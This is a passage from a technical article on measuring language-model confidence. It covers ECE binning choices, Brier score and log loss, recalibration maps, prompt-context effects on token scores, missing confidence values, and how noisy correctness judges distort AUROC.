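| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.075 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.285.

### Bin edges and round numbers

The table puts a score that falls exactly on a bin edge into the higher bin, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) does. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses the opposite rule, which moves the two answers at 0.90 down a bin, away from the one at 0.95, and raises the ECE to 0.295. The ECE was lower when they shared a bin because the answer at 0.95 was right, so its slight underconfidence cancelled a little of the overconfidence at 0.90. Merging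 bins never raises the ECE, and it lowers the ECE whenever the bins' gaps between confidence and accuracy have opposite signs.

The rule for assigning scores on a bin edge hardly matters when scores are continuous, since few land exactly on an edge. It can matter for verbalised confidence, because a model that answers in steps of 5 percentage points puts every second value on an edge of the ten bins. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.90 and are all correct, while the other half have 0.95 and are correct 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.025 if the rule puts 0.90 in the top bin with 0.95, but 0.125 if it puts 0.90 in the bin below.

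The number of bins also affects ECE. Five equal bins give the ten answers an ECE of 0.205 or 0.165, depending on the edge rule, and a single bin gives 0.105. Rounding in computer arithmetic can change the result too. In standard double precision, 6 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.6, so code that calculates bin edges by multiplication can put a score of 0.60 in the bin below. With the table's edge rule, this changes the ECE from 0.285 to 0.245.

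When a score takes only a few values, the simplest remedy is to give each value its own bin. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) did this for self-consistency with ten samples, using eleven bins centred on 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1. With one bin per value, the ECE on the ten answers is 0.295. Overconfident values contribute 0.200 and underconfident ones 0.095, and the difference of 0.105 is the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

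### Noise, equal-mass bins and smoothing

A binned ECE is usually too high, even for a perfectly calibrated score. If ten answers have a confidence of 0.8 and each really has an 80% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 0.8 by about 0.097 on average. With 1,000 answers, the expected difference is about 0.010. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. A small specialist test set can therefore have a higher ECE than a large general one just because it is smaller. Drawing random subsets of the general set, each as large as the specialist set, makes the comparison fairer.

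Equal-mass bins put the same number of answers in each bin. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), modern models tend to state high confidence, so the last few equal-width bins often hold most of the answers. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found consistently less bias with equal-mass bins in simulations based on image classifiers. Round numbers are still a problem, though, because answers with the same confidence can end up in different bins. With five bins of two answers each, the two answers at 0.90, one right and one wrong, must be separated, and the ECE is 0.205 or 0.175 depending on which goes into the top bin.

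*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that binned estimates are inconsistent, meaning that they need not approach the true error as the test set grows. Opposite gaps inside a fixed bin keep cancelling however many answers it holds. Smoothed estimators remove the bins and average each answer's gap with those of answers at nearby scores, within a range set by a bandwidth that must be chosen. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a version of smooth ECE that sets the bandwidth automatically, at the value where it equals the resulting error. The result does not depend on where bin edges fall, but it need not equal the binned ECE.

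In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead fit a correction to the scores on part of the test data and measure how much it improves a suitable loss on the rest. A poor correction can only make the estimate too low on average. They compared estimators on 176 classifiers of tabular data, using simulated labels so that the true error was known. Most methods that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out variants. Equal-mass ECE was still statistically tied with their default method on absolute estimation error. The median true error was only 0.012, and noise matters most when the error is that small. The choice of estimator changes little for a language model that is overconfident by 0.3.

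### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. With $y_i = 1$ for a right answer, $y_i = 0$ for a wrong one and confidence $c_i$,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\right].$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.225, of which the wrong answer at 0.90 contributes 0.081. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6, the model's accuracy, would score 0.24, so the model's Brier score is only about 6% lower than this baseline. Its log loss is also only slightly lower, at 0.659 against 0.673. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and a single wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% makes it infinite. To prevent this, software often keeps confidence scores slightly above 0 and below 1, but the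 result then depends on the limits chosen.

Both are proper scores, which means that nobody can improve the expected result by reporting anything other than the true probability. For the Brier score, a short calculation shows why. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and gets confidence $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on $c$, and the first is zero only at $c = p$. Let $p(c)$ be the share of right answers among those with confidence $c$. Averaging over all answers then splits the Brier score into two parts:

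$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(c - p(c))^2\right]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p(c)\,(1-p(c))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The calibration term of the Brier score is the squared counterpart of ECE. The refinement term measures how mixed the answers at each confidence value are, and it is zero when every value has only right or only wrong answers. For the ten answers, calibration is 0.125 and refinement is 0.100, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. A constant confidence of 0.6 has better calibration, at 0, but its refinement of 0.24 makes its overall score worse. Ten answers are far too few for a serious estimate, since a value that occurs once always looks perfectly refined. The split is also exact only when the answers in each group have identical confidence scores, and wider bins leave a remainder. Every proper score, including log loss, splits in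 the same way.

Accuracy affects the Brier score as well. If a model gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its Brier score is 0.24 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.0475 when it is right 95% of the time. Brier scores from an easy and a hard domain are therefore not comparable unless the evaluator reports each next to the score that this constant confidence would get in the same domain.

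### How an uninformative score gets a low ECE

As a deliberate test of constant confidence, Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, measured an image classifier's mean accuracy on 10,000 labelled images and used that number as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. The classifier's original ECE was 0.094. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, reduced it to 0.026, and the constant reduced it to 0.002. The predictions did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.1%. Judged only by accuracy and ECE, the constant would have seemed the best method. But it raised log loss from 0.65 to 1.45, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.57. The Brier score also showed the constant's weakness, and AUROC would have too.

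Language models sometimes give nearly the same confidence score to every answer. Müller and colleagues' benchmark covers seven sets of science and mathematics questions. In a first experiment, on multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen answer letter as the confidence score. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made most model families put nearly all the probability on one letter. When every score is close to 1, ECE is roughly the error rate, so it is about 0.05 for a model that is right 95% of the time and 0.60 for one that is right 40% of the time. Müller and colleagues compare two reliability diagrams from their results. The scores with no meaningful relation to correctness have a lower ECE than the informative scores, and their AUROC is only slightly lower. They therefore recommend inspecting the diagram as well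 as the summary numbers.

The second experiment used 685,000 long answers from 12 models, with ten samples per prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about each option separately and judged it correct or incorrect. Four estimators gave very different diagrams:

- Verbalised confidence clustered on a few high values and bore no meaningful relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. Some reasoning models, notably the gpt-oss family, did better.
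- P(True) was often near 1 whether or not the answer was right.
- Claim-conditioned probability, which multiplies a confidence value for every token, fell towards 0 as answers grew longer.
- Self-consistency matched accuracy well.

The last result comes from answers that end in a number or a verdict on one option. A program can usually tell whether two samples of this kind agree, but free-text samples are harder to compare.

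Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, reached a different result on training. They tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark, and in the Qwen3 family, the models trained further after pretraining had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base models. The results may differ because Tao and colleagues measured confidence using the token probabilities of the whole response, a stated number and the hedging words in the text, whereas Müller and colleagues used the probability of one letter. Tao and colleagues also found that good calibration did not reliably mean that wrong answers received lower confidence than right ones.

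Matta and colleagues tested this separation on 1,500 short factual questions with a Qwen reasoning model and 16 samples per question. Their calibration metric, RMSCE, is the square root of the average squared gap across 20 bins, so it penalises large gaps more than ECE does.

| Estimator | RMSCE (lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 |
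| Self-consistency | 0.251 | 0.825 |

Here the two metrics agree on the best method. They disagree in a smaller comparison on 200 questions per task, where a Llama model with additional training on human preferences had a slightly better RMSCE than its counterpart (0.325 against 0.365) but a lower AUROC (0.498 against 0.591). The counterpart is named Llama-3.1-70B in the text, but the full results list the same figures under Llama-3.3-70B, so the models may differ in more than that training. Another small model has a verbalised RMSCE of 0.000 and no AUROC. It probably got every question wrong and stated a confidence of zero each time, which would be perfect calibration but no help in choosing between answers.

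Their broader objection is that a calibrated score need not behave like a probability. Confidence in the different possible answers to one question should add up to 1, but for verbalised confidence the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average. Confidence in the answer to a two-step question should also never exceed confidence in the answer to its second step when the first step's answer is supplied. Self-consistency broke this rule on 31% of questions, though that figure probably includes some chance violations, because a share of 16 samples can easily be off by 0.1. Verbalised confidence broke it on only 4.9%, but mainly because nearly all its values were close to 1. ECE detects neither failure, and both matter most to systems that combine confidence across several answers or steps.

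### Recalibration maps and what they do to AUROC

A recalibration map replaces each confidence score with a corrected one. The evaluator fits the map on labelled answers, then applies it to new ones. Berta and colleagues count three maps among the standard methods.

**Platt scaling** computes $\sigma(as + b)$, where $s$ is the original score, often expressed as the log-odds $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ of a confidence $c$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. Minimising log loss is the usual way to fit $a$ and $b$.

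**Isotonic regression** fits a step function that never decreases. It starts with the share of right answers at each score, and wherever a higher score has a lower share than the one before, it replaces both shares with their average. On the ten answers, the scores from 0.50 to 0.70 all become 0.50, those at 0.80 and 0.90 become 0.75, the lowest becomes 0, and the highest becomes 1.

**Temperature scaling** divides the logits, the model's raw scores for the options, by one number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident.

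AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change when the same strictly increasing map is applied to every score in the comparison. Platt scaling is strictly increasing when $a$ is positive. If higher scores went with more errors in the fitting data, the fitted $a$ is negative and the map reverses the order, turning an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4. Temperature scaling of a single right-or-wrong score is also strictly increasing, because it is Platt scaling on the log-odds scale with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

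Isotonic regression preserves the order of the scores but creates ties. On the ten answers, the number of tied pairs of one right and one wrong answer rises from two to seven, and AUROC rises from 0.667 to 0.771. The increase is an artifact of fitting and testing on the same answers, because the regression merged exactly those scores that were in the wrong order. On new answers, the ties can raise or lower AUROC.

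When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change how they rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives the options on one question probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and those on another 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The second question ranks higher because its top probability is larger. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1 for each question. The top probabilities become 0.67 and 0.58, so the first question now ranks higher. The chosen answers stay the same, but AUROC can change because it depends on the ranking. Müller and colleagues argue, without testing it, that temperature scaling could not repair the collapsed letter probabilities, because once one letter's lead is very large, the exact size of the lead is mostly noise.

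### A map fitted on easy questions

Recalibration ties the scores to the model's accuracy on the data used for fitting. In the earlier example, the score is either high or low, and three quarters of right answers and one quarter of wrong ones get the high score. Suppose an evaluator fits a recalibration map on general questions, where the model is right 80% of the time, and then uses it on specialist questions, where the model is right 30% of the time.

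| | Confidence from the map | Share right, general | Share right, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Low score | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

On the specialist questions, the mean confidence is 0.71 but the accuracy is 0.30, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.41. The AUROC is 0.75 on both sets. The Brier score on the specialist questions is 0.34, worse than the 0.21 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of 0.3.

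If only the share of right answers has changed, the evaluator can adjust for it by multiplying every corrected score's odds by 0.107, because the odds of being right were 4 to 1 and are now 3 to 7. The high score's odds of 12 to 1 become about 1.29 to 1, or a score of 0.56. On the log-odds scale, this is a change in Platt scaling's $b$. Temperature scaling cannot make this change, because it never moves a score across 0.5, and the low score has to go from 0.57 to 0.13. The evaluator has to know the new accuracy, which usually means labelling some specialist answers. If the harder questions have also changed how scores are distributed among right or wrong answers, the evaluator has to refit the map instead.

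Fitting a separate map for each domain can also raise the pooled AUROC, which is computed over all the answers together. Suppose the test set has 1,000 questions from each domain. The pooled AUROC is 0.75 with one map for both domains and 0.85 with separate maps, although the AUROC within each domain is still 0.75. It rises because the recalibrated scores now also reflect which domain a question comes from, and general answers are right more often. This helps a reviewer with a single queue for both domains, but the confidence score is no better at picking out the errors within either one.

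## Choosing and fixing the way confidence is read

Recalibration adjusts an existing score, but the way an evaluator measures the score in the first place can change AUROC, even within one domain. The token score is the clearest case, because token probabilities depend on the prompt as well as the answer. An evaluator can put any text before an answer and compute the probability the model then assigns to the answer's tokens, so one answer from one model can have many token scores.

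### The same answers after three different texts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this matters. They ran five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and four subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. This gave 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The model gave a short guess and the probability that it was correct in a single reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the verbalised confidence and the correctness label fixed, and computed the token score of the answer in three contexts:

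- **Bare question:** the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the scored answer opens the model's reply.
- **"Answer:" slot:** the user's message is the question alone, and the reply opens with "Answer:".
- **"Guess:" slot:** the user's message is the prompt that asked for a guess and a probability, and the reply opens with "Guess:", as it did when the model produced the answer.

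| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token score, bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score, "Answer:" slot | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token score, "Guess:" slot | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Verbalised confidence has a higher AUROC than the token score read after the bare question, but a lower AUROC than the token score read in the "Guess:" slot. The token score's AUROC was higher in the "Guess:" slot in all 20 settings. In 8 of them, the method with the higher AUROC changed between the two contexts, and the 95% interval for the difference between methods excluded zero in both. In 5 more, the point estimates also changed order, but at least one of the two intervals included zero.

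Rescaling cannot explain this rise, because a strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged. The new context must have changed the order of some answers. For example, a wrong answer might score higher than a right one after the bare question (0.10 against 0.05) but lower in the "Guess:" slot (0.60 against 0.90). Kim and Kang also fitted an isotonic map separately in each context to remove differences in scale. The Brier score was still lower in the "Guess:" slot (0.170) than after the bare question (0.196).

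Reading the token score in the "Guess:" slot instead of after the bare question barely changed its mean ECE, because large changes in individual settings cancelled out. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, and above it in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. The "Guess:" slot gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten settings where the model was right more than half the time, and in none where it was right less than half the time. Recalibration maps did not transfer. An isotonic map fitted in the "Guess:" slot and applied to scores from the bare question gave a Brier score 0.124 worse, on average, than a map fitted on the bare question.

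The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. It also shrank when the prompt listed lettered options and the models replied with one letter. AUROC then shifted by 0.043 on average, never enough to change which method was better. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or reasoning before the answer.

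### Which part of the prompt matters

Kim and Kang combined four prompts with both markers at the start of the reply to find out which change in the text caused the rise. The mean AUROC of the token score was as follows.

| Prompt | Reply opens with "Answer:" | Reply opens with "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
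| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the gain comes from a plain instruction to give only a short guess. A plausible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test directly, is that without this instruction the model's most probable reply may be a full sentence, so a bare name gets a low probability whether or not it is right. In the "Guess:" column, the request for a probability hardly affected AUROC but raised the mean token score from 0.663 to 0.732. The effect of each edit depends on the order in which the edits are made, so no part of the prompt accounts for a fixed share of the total.

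The description "a prompt without a confidence request" is therefore too vague for reporting where a token score came from, because it fits both the question alone and the short-guess instruction. With "Answer:" as the marker, switching between those two prompts changed which method was better in three settings under AUROC and four under ECE. Published comparisons also use different prompts. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies that compared verbalised confidence with a probability-based score. Nine methods took the probability-based score from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six took it from one that did. They conclude that no context is neutral. If a model scores its own answer before giving it, they recommend using the prompt that produced the answer.

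### Which answer the score describes

Kim and Kang's alignment rule requires the verbalised confidence, the token score and the correctness label to refer to the same answer by the same model. An evaluator breaks this rule by computing the token score of the benchmark's reference answer instead of the model's own. In the "Guess:" slot, this raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answer's token score separated right from wrong answers well, averaging 0.460 when the model's own answer was right and 0.105 when it was wrong, but a deployed system has no reference answer to score.

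A threshold set on a model's own answers would probably be too strict for a system that checks answers from another source. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question under the short-guess instruction. When scored after the bare question, the two answers had nearly the same mean token score. When scored in the "Guess:" slot, the answer generated there scored 0.187 higher than the other, because greedy decoding had picked the most probable token at each step in that context.

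Verbalised confidence in a supplied answer is also fragile. On TriviaQA, the benchmark's main form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than the first alias on its list of accepted answers. Across all four question sets, the correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer, and in 22% of pairs it got less.

### Changes in wording that should not matter

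Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three metrics for such changes that don't need correctness labels. They tested ten estimators on eleven models, using 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Only five of the estimators could run on GPT-4o.

**Robustness** concerns the prompt. The model answers each question under ten rewordings of the instruction, and the evaluator keeps the replies that mean the same as the reply to the default wording. If $c_{i,m}$ is the confidence on question $i$ under wording $m$, then

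$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_m(c_{i,m}).$$

**Stability** applies the same formula to ten answers sampled from one prompt and takes the standard deviation within the largest group of answers with the same meaning.

**Sensitivity** measures whether confidence changes when the meaning changes. Let $D_i(A, B)$ be the mean absolute difference in confidence between answers in group $A$ and answers in group $B$. Then

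$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|D_i(\text{largest}, \text{smallest}) - D_i(\text{largest}, \text{largest})\right|.$$

A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows what calibration and AUROC leave out. Each question has a chance $q$ of getting a right answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the estimator gives confidence $q$ to every answer to that question. These scores are calibrated by construction. The density of $q$ is $2q$ among right answers, and the share of wrong answers with a lower value is $2q - q^2$, so

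$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2q\,(2q - q^2)\,dq = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

The estimator ignores the answer completely, yet both its calibration and its AUROC look good. Its sensitivity is 0.

P(IK), the probe that uses only the question, had an ECE of 0.08, an AUROC of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 0 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Seven of the ten estimators had a sensitivity below 0.1 on every benchmark, while almost all had a robustness and stability above 0.9. Low sensitivity matters little when each question has one answer and a reviewer wants to know which answers to check. But an estimator with low sensitivity is as little help as semantic entropy for choosing between answers to the same question.

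These metrics depend on the scale of the scores. On PopQA, for example, Platt scaling left the token score's AUROC at 0.84 but cut its sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04. Sensitivity also uses absolute differences, so an estimator can score well even if it gives more confidence to the wrong answer. If labels are available, within-question AUROC avoids both problems, because it compares only right and wrong answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a within-question AUROC of 0.650 for a probe on Qwen3-14B. Across the paper's four benchmarks and two models, within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than AUROC over all answers.

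The token score's robustness was about 0.95 in Xia and colleagues' tests, which seems to contradict Kim and Kang, but the choice of prompts probably explains the difference. All ten of Xia and colleagues' rewordings told the model to give only the answer, and adding that kind of instruction caused most of the change in Kim and Kang's ablation. Averages can also hide large individual failures. SAPLMA, a probe that uses the activations at the end of the answer, gave a confidence of 1.00 to "Concave" and 0.07 to "Concave lens" as answers to the same question. Verbalised confidence was less robust to rewording the confidence request (0.913) than to rewording the question prompt (0.986).

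### Scales, samples and reasoning

Token scores require a rule for combining token probabilities. Kim and Kang compared the length-normalised score with the probability of the first token alone. The choice between them changed the AUROC difference between token and verbalised confidence by 0.070 on average when the token score was read after the bare question, and by 0.026 when it was read in the "Guess:" slot.

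Verbalised confidence requires a rating scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right.

A scale from 0 to 20 improved every model's score on the study's main metric, which measures how well high stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama-4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The metric counts confidence as high if it is above a single cut-off, either 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, only a 10 is above either cut-off, which may explain part of the poor results for short scales. It is therefore useful to compare AUROC on source data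 too when considering a different scale. Unusual ranges gave worse results. When the prompt asked for a number from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of replies were clearly outside the range, depending on the model.

A self-consistency score depends on the number of samples and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. If a fresh sample agrees with the answer with probability $p$, the score from $n$ samples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.7$, this is 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.07 with 40. Temperature changes $p$ itself. If a question has two possible one-token answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the expected agreement with the first is 0.94 at temperature 0.5, 0.80 at 1 and 0.67 at 2. At temperature 0 every sample is normally the same, so agreement between samples doesn't indicate confidence.

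Temperature can also affect probes. When Xi and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 1.5 to generate training data, they reselected the probe settings on validation data, and the chosen layer changed for one of their two models.

Turning reasoning on can change the answers as well as the confidence, so comparing the two modes means comparing two systems. Evaluators also have to choose whether a token score covers the final answer or the whole reasoning text, and which confidence number to use if one appears in the reasoning as well as after the answer. Reasoning does not remove overconfidence. In Xi and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B reasoned before answering, and its verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.178 on TriviaQA and 0.661 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions of which it got under 7% right.

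### Missing confidence scores

Methods that need a number in a fixed format fail on some answers, and the failure rate can change with the domain. Xi and colleagues obtained a usable number from Qwen3-14B for 98% of its answers on TriviaQA but only 72% on NQ-open, a set of questions from web searches. Their probe scored all the answers. In Kim and Kang's main test, the lowest rate of usable numbers was 90%, in a setting where long answers often reached the 32-token limit before the model stated a probability. In a second test with a scale from 0 to 100, they accepted only replies with the right label before the number, which left 26% of Llama-3-8B's answers.

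Excluding these failures biases a comparison because they are rarely a random sample. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly but gives no verbalised confidence for 200 answers, 160 of which are wrong. Accuracy on the other 800 is 57.5% instead of 50%. If a probe scores all 1,000 answers, its AUROC includes the 200 that the AUROC for verbalised confidence leaves out.

Filling the gaps with a default value causes a different bias. Suppose verbalised confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 on the 800 answers that include a number. Giving the other 200 a confidence of 0 raises the AUROC to 0.78, because a missing number is now treated as a sign of error. If only 100 of the 200 were wrong, the same default would lower it to 0.66. A default of 0.5 isn't neutral either, because it might fall in the middle of one estimator's scores and below nearly all of another's.

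Assigning a default confidence of 0 to unscored answers also makes the wrong ones look perfectly calibrated. In Xi and colleagues' data, this lowered the ECE of Qwen3-14B's verbalised confidence on SimpleQA from 0.661 to 0.545 with no change in the model's replies. Restricting all methods to questions on which each had enough valid scores gave 0.665. The probe-based methods kept their large advantage over verbalised confidence however missing scores were handled, but a smaller advantage might not hold.

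An evaluation should report the share of answers that have a score in each domain, separately for right and wrong answers. It should compare estimators on the answers that all of them scored, and report how many answers that leaves. In Xi and colleagues' comparison, only 690 of 1,000 NQ-open questions remained for Qwen3-14B. The evaluation should also report a result for all answers, handling missing scores as the deployed system will. If that system sends every unscored answer to a reviewer first, unscored answers should be ranked with a default score of 0, and the AUROC of 0.78 in the example measures the system's real performance.

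### The order of decisions, and their cost

With so many choices, an evaluator can often find a procedure that makes a preferred estimator win. Three contexts and two ways of combining token probabilities already give six procedures. In 17 of Kim and Kang's 20 settings, some of the six gave verbalised confidence the higher AUROC and others the token score. The evaluator should therefore settle the procedure on source data before seeing any target-domain results, in an order that puts each decision before those that depend on it:

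1. Fix the prompt, decoding settings, reasoning mode and token limit, because these determine the answers.
2. Fix the correctness rule, because later tuning needs labels.
3. For each estimator, fix the exact answer string and the full text before it, including the chat template, then the token aggregation, rating scale, samples or probe layer. Xi and colleagues chose their probe's layer and other settings on TriviaQA validation data alone.
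4. Fix the parser, the number of retries and the treatment of missing scores.
5. Fit any recalibration map or threshold on scores obtained in exactly this way.
6. Fix the metrics, the ECE bins and the method for calculating intervals.

Kim and Kang's reporting checklist covers most of these items for token and verbalised confidence. It also includes AUROC alongside ECE, and the source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model. Authors should call one method better than another only when the paired interval for the difference between them excludes zero.

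The report should also state how much computation each method uses per answer. Suppose a reasoning model writes 1,000 tokens for each answer. A stated number adds a few tokens, but self-consistency with ten further samples adds 10,000, and semantic entropy may need up to 45 comparisons of meaning in addition to those samples. Most of the work for a probe is in training it, for which Xi and colleagues needed labelled answers to 10,000 questions. If self-consistency beats a single stated number, the extra computation may be the reason. A fairer test would give verbalised confidence the same amount of computation, for example by averaging the numbers from ten separate requests about the same answer, or would plot AUROC against tokens per answer for both methods.

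## Deciding which answers count as correct

AUROC compares confidence scores with correctness labels, and for free-text answers the labels are estimates too. A judge must decide whether an answer means the same as the benchmark's reference answer, and judges often disagree.

### One answer, several verdicts

Suppose the question is where Marie Curie was born, the reference is "Warsaw", and the model replies "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland." Any reader would accept this answer, but it fails exact match because the two strings differ.

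Word-overlap metrics count the words that the reply shares with the reference. Here they share one word, which is one of seven in the reply and the only one in the reference, so precision is 1/7 and recall is 1. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.25. ROUGE-L, a common overlap metric, measures the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, which gives the same numbers here. Embedding similarity compares vectors that a neural network computes from the two texts. A model judge is a language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and labels the answer right or wrong.

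AUROC requires each answer to be labelled correct or incorrect, so most of these metrics also need a cut-off. The cut-offs below come from *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025), which collects some from earlier studies and tests others.

| Judge | Score of the reply | Cut-off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no match | none | wrong |
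| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | right |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | wrong |
| SQuAD F1 (shared words in any order) | 0.25 | 0.3 | wrong |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.00 | 1.0 | right |
| Embedding similarity | depends on the network | 0.4 or 0.9 | either |
| Model judge | none | none | almost certainly right |
| Person | none | none | right |

Overlap metrics can also score wrong answers as correct. If the reference answer is "Warsaw", the response "Warsaw, Indiana" has an F1 of 0.67, which passes every F1 cut-off in the table, and "Kraków, not Warsaw" has a recall of 1.

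Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. A prompted 72-billion-parameter model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, agreed most closely with the human grades. ROUGE-L recall came next. For ROUGE-L F1 and embedding similarity, agreement depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between datasets. The prompt asked for a complete sentence, which makes F1 look worse than it would for one-word replies.

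### Errors unrelated to confidence

Suppose a judge makes mistakes, but for right answers and for wrong answers alike, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the confidence score. Let $P$ be the share of accepted answers that are really right, $N$ the share of rejected answers that are really wrong, and $A$ the true AUROC. The measured AUROC compares a random accepted answer with a random rejected one:

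- With probability $PN$, both labels are correct, and the accepted answer outranks the rejected one with probability $A$.
- With probability $(1-P)(1-N)$, both labels are incorrect, and this chance is $1-A$.
- Otherwise, both answers are right or both are wrong, and the chance is 0.5.

(Ties count half, as before.) Adding these up gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (P + N - 1)(A - 0.5).$$

The judge's errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. The size of the effect depends on the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts), its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects), and how often the model is right. The table assumes a true AUROC of 0.80 throughout.

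| Model's accuracy | Judge's sensitivity and specificity | $P$ | $N$ | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9 each | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 0.9 each | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.8 each | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

When the model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, the judge rejects 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones. Most of the answers it rejects are therefore correct, and ranking them high does not improve the confidence score's measured performance. An evaluator who compared the first two rows would conclude that confidence works better on the harder questions, although it works equally well on both sets.

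In their main text, Santilli and colleagues call AUROC a "noisy but unbiased" estimator when label errors are independent of the scores. The derivation above contradicts this, and so does their own appendix, where they derive an equivalent formula and conclude that the estimate is biased towards 0.5. Independent errors still preserve the expected ranking of estimators within one domain as long as $P + N$ is greater than 1, because $P$ and $N$ are the same for every estimator tested on the same answers. In the appendix, Santilli and colleagues also treat $P$ and $N$ as constant properties of the judge, but the first two rows of the table show that they change with the model's accuracy, so independent errors distort comparisons of AUROC between domains.

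*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for the measured AUROC when a share $p$ of labels flips at random, $A(1-2p) + p$. It matches the formula above when half the answers are right. At 95% accuracy with 10% of labels flipped, it gives 0.74, while the formula above gives 0.59.

### Errors that follow confidence

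Label errors can change the ranking when they depend on something that also affects the confidence score. Answer length is the best-documented case. Without length normalisation, longer answers get lower token scores, and their extra words also lower ROUGE-L F1 by reducing precision. A long correct answer can then get both a low confidence score and a "wrong" label, which inflates the score's AUROC.

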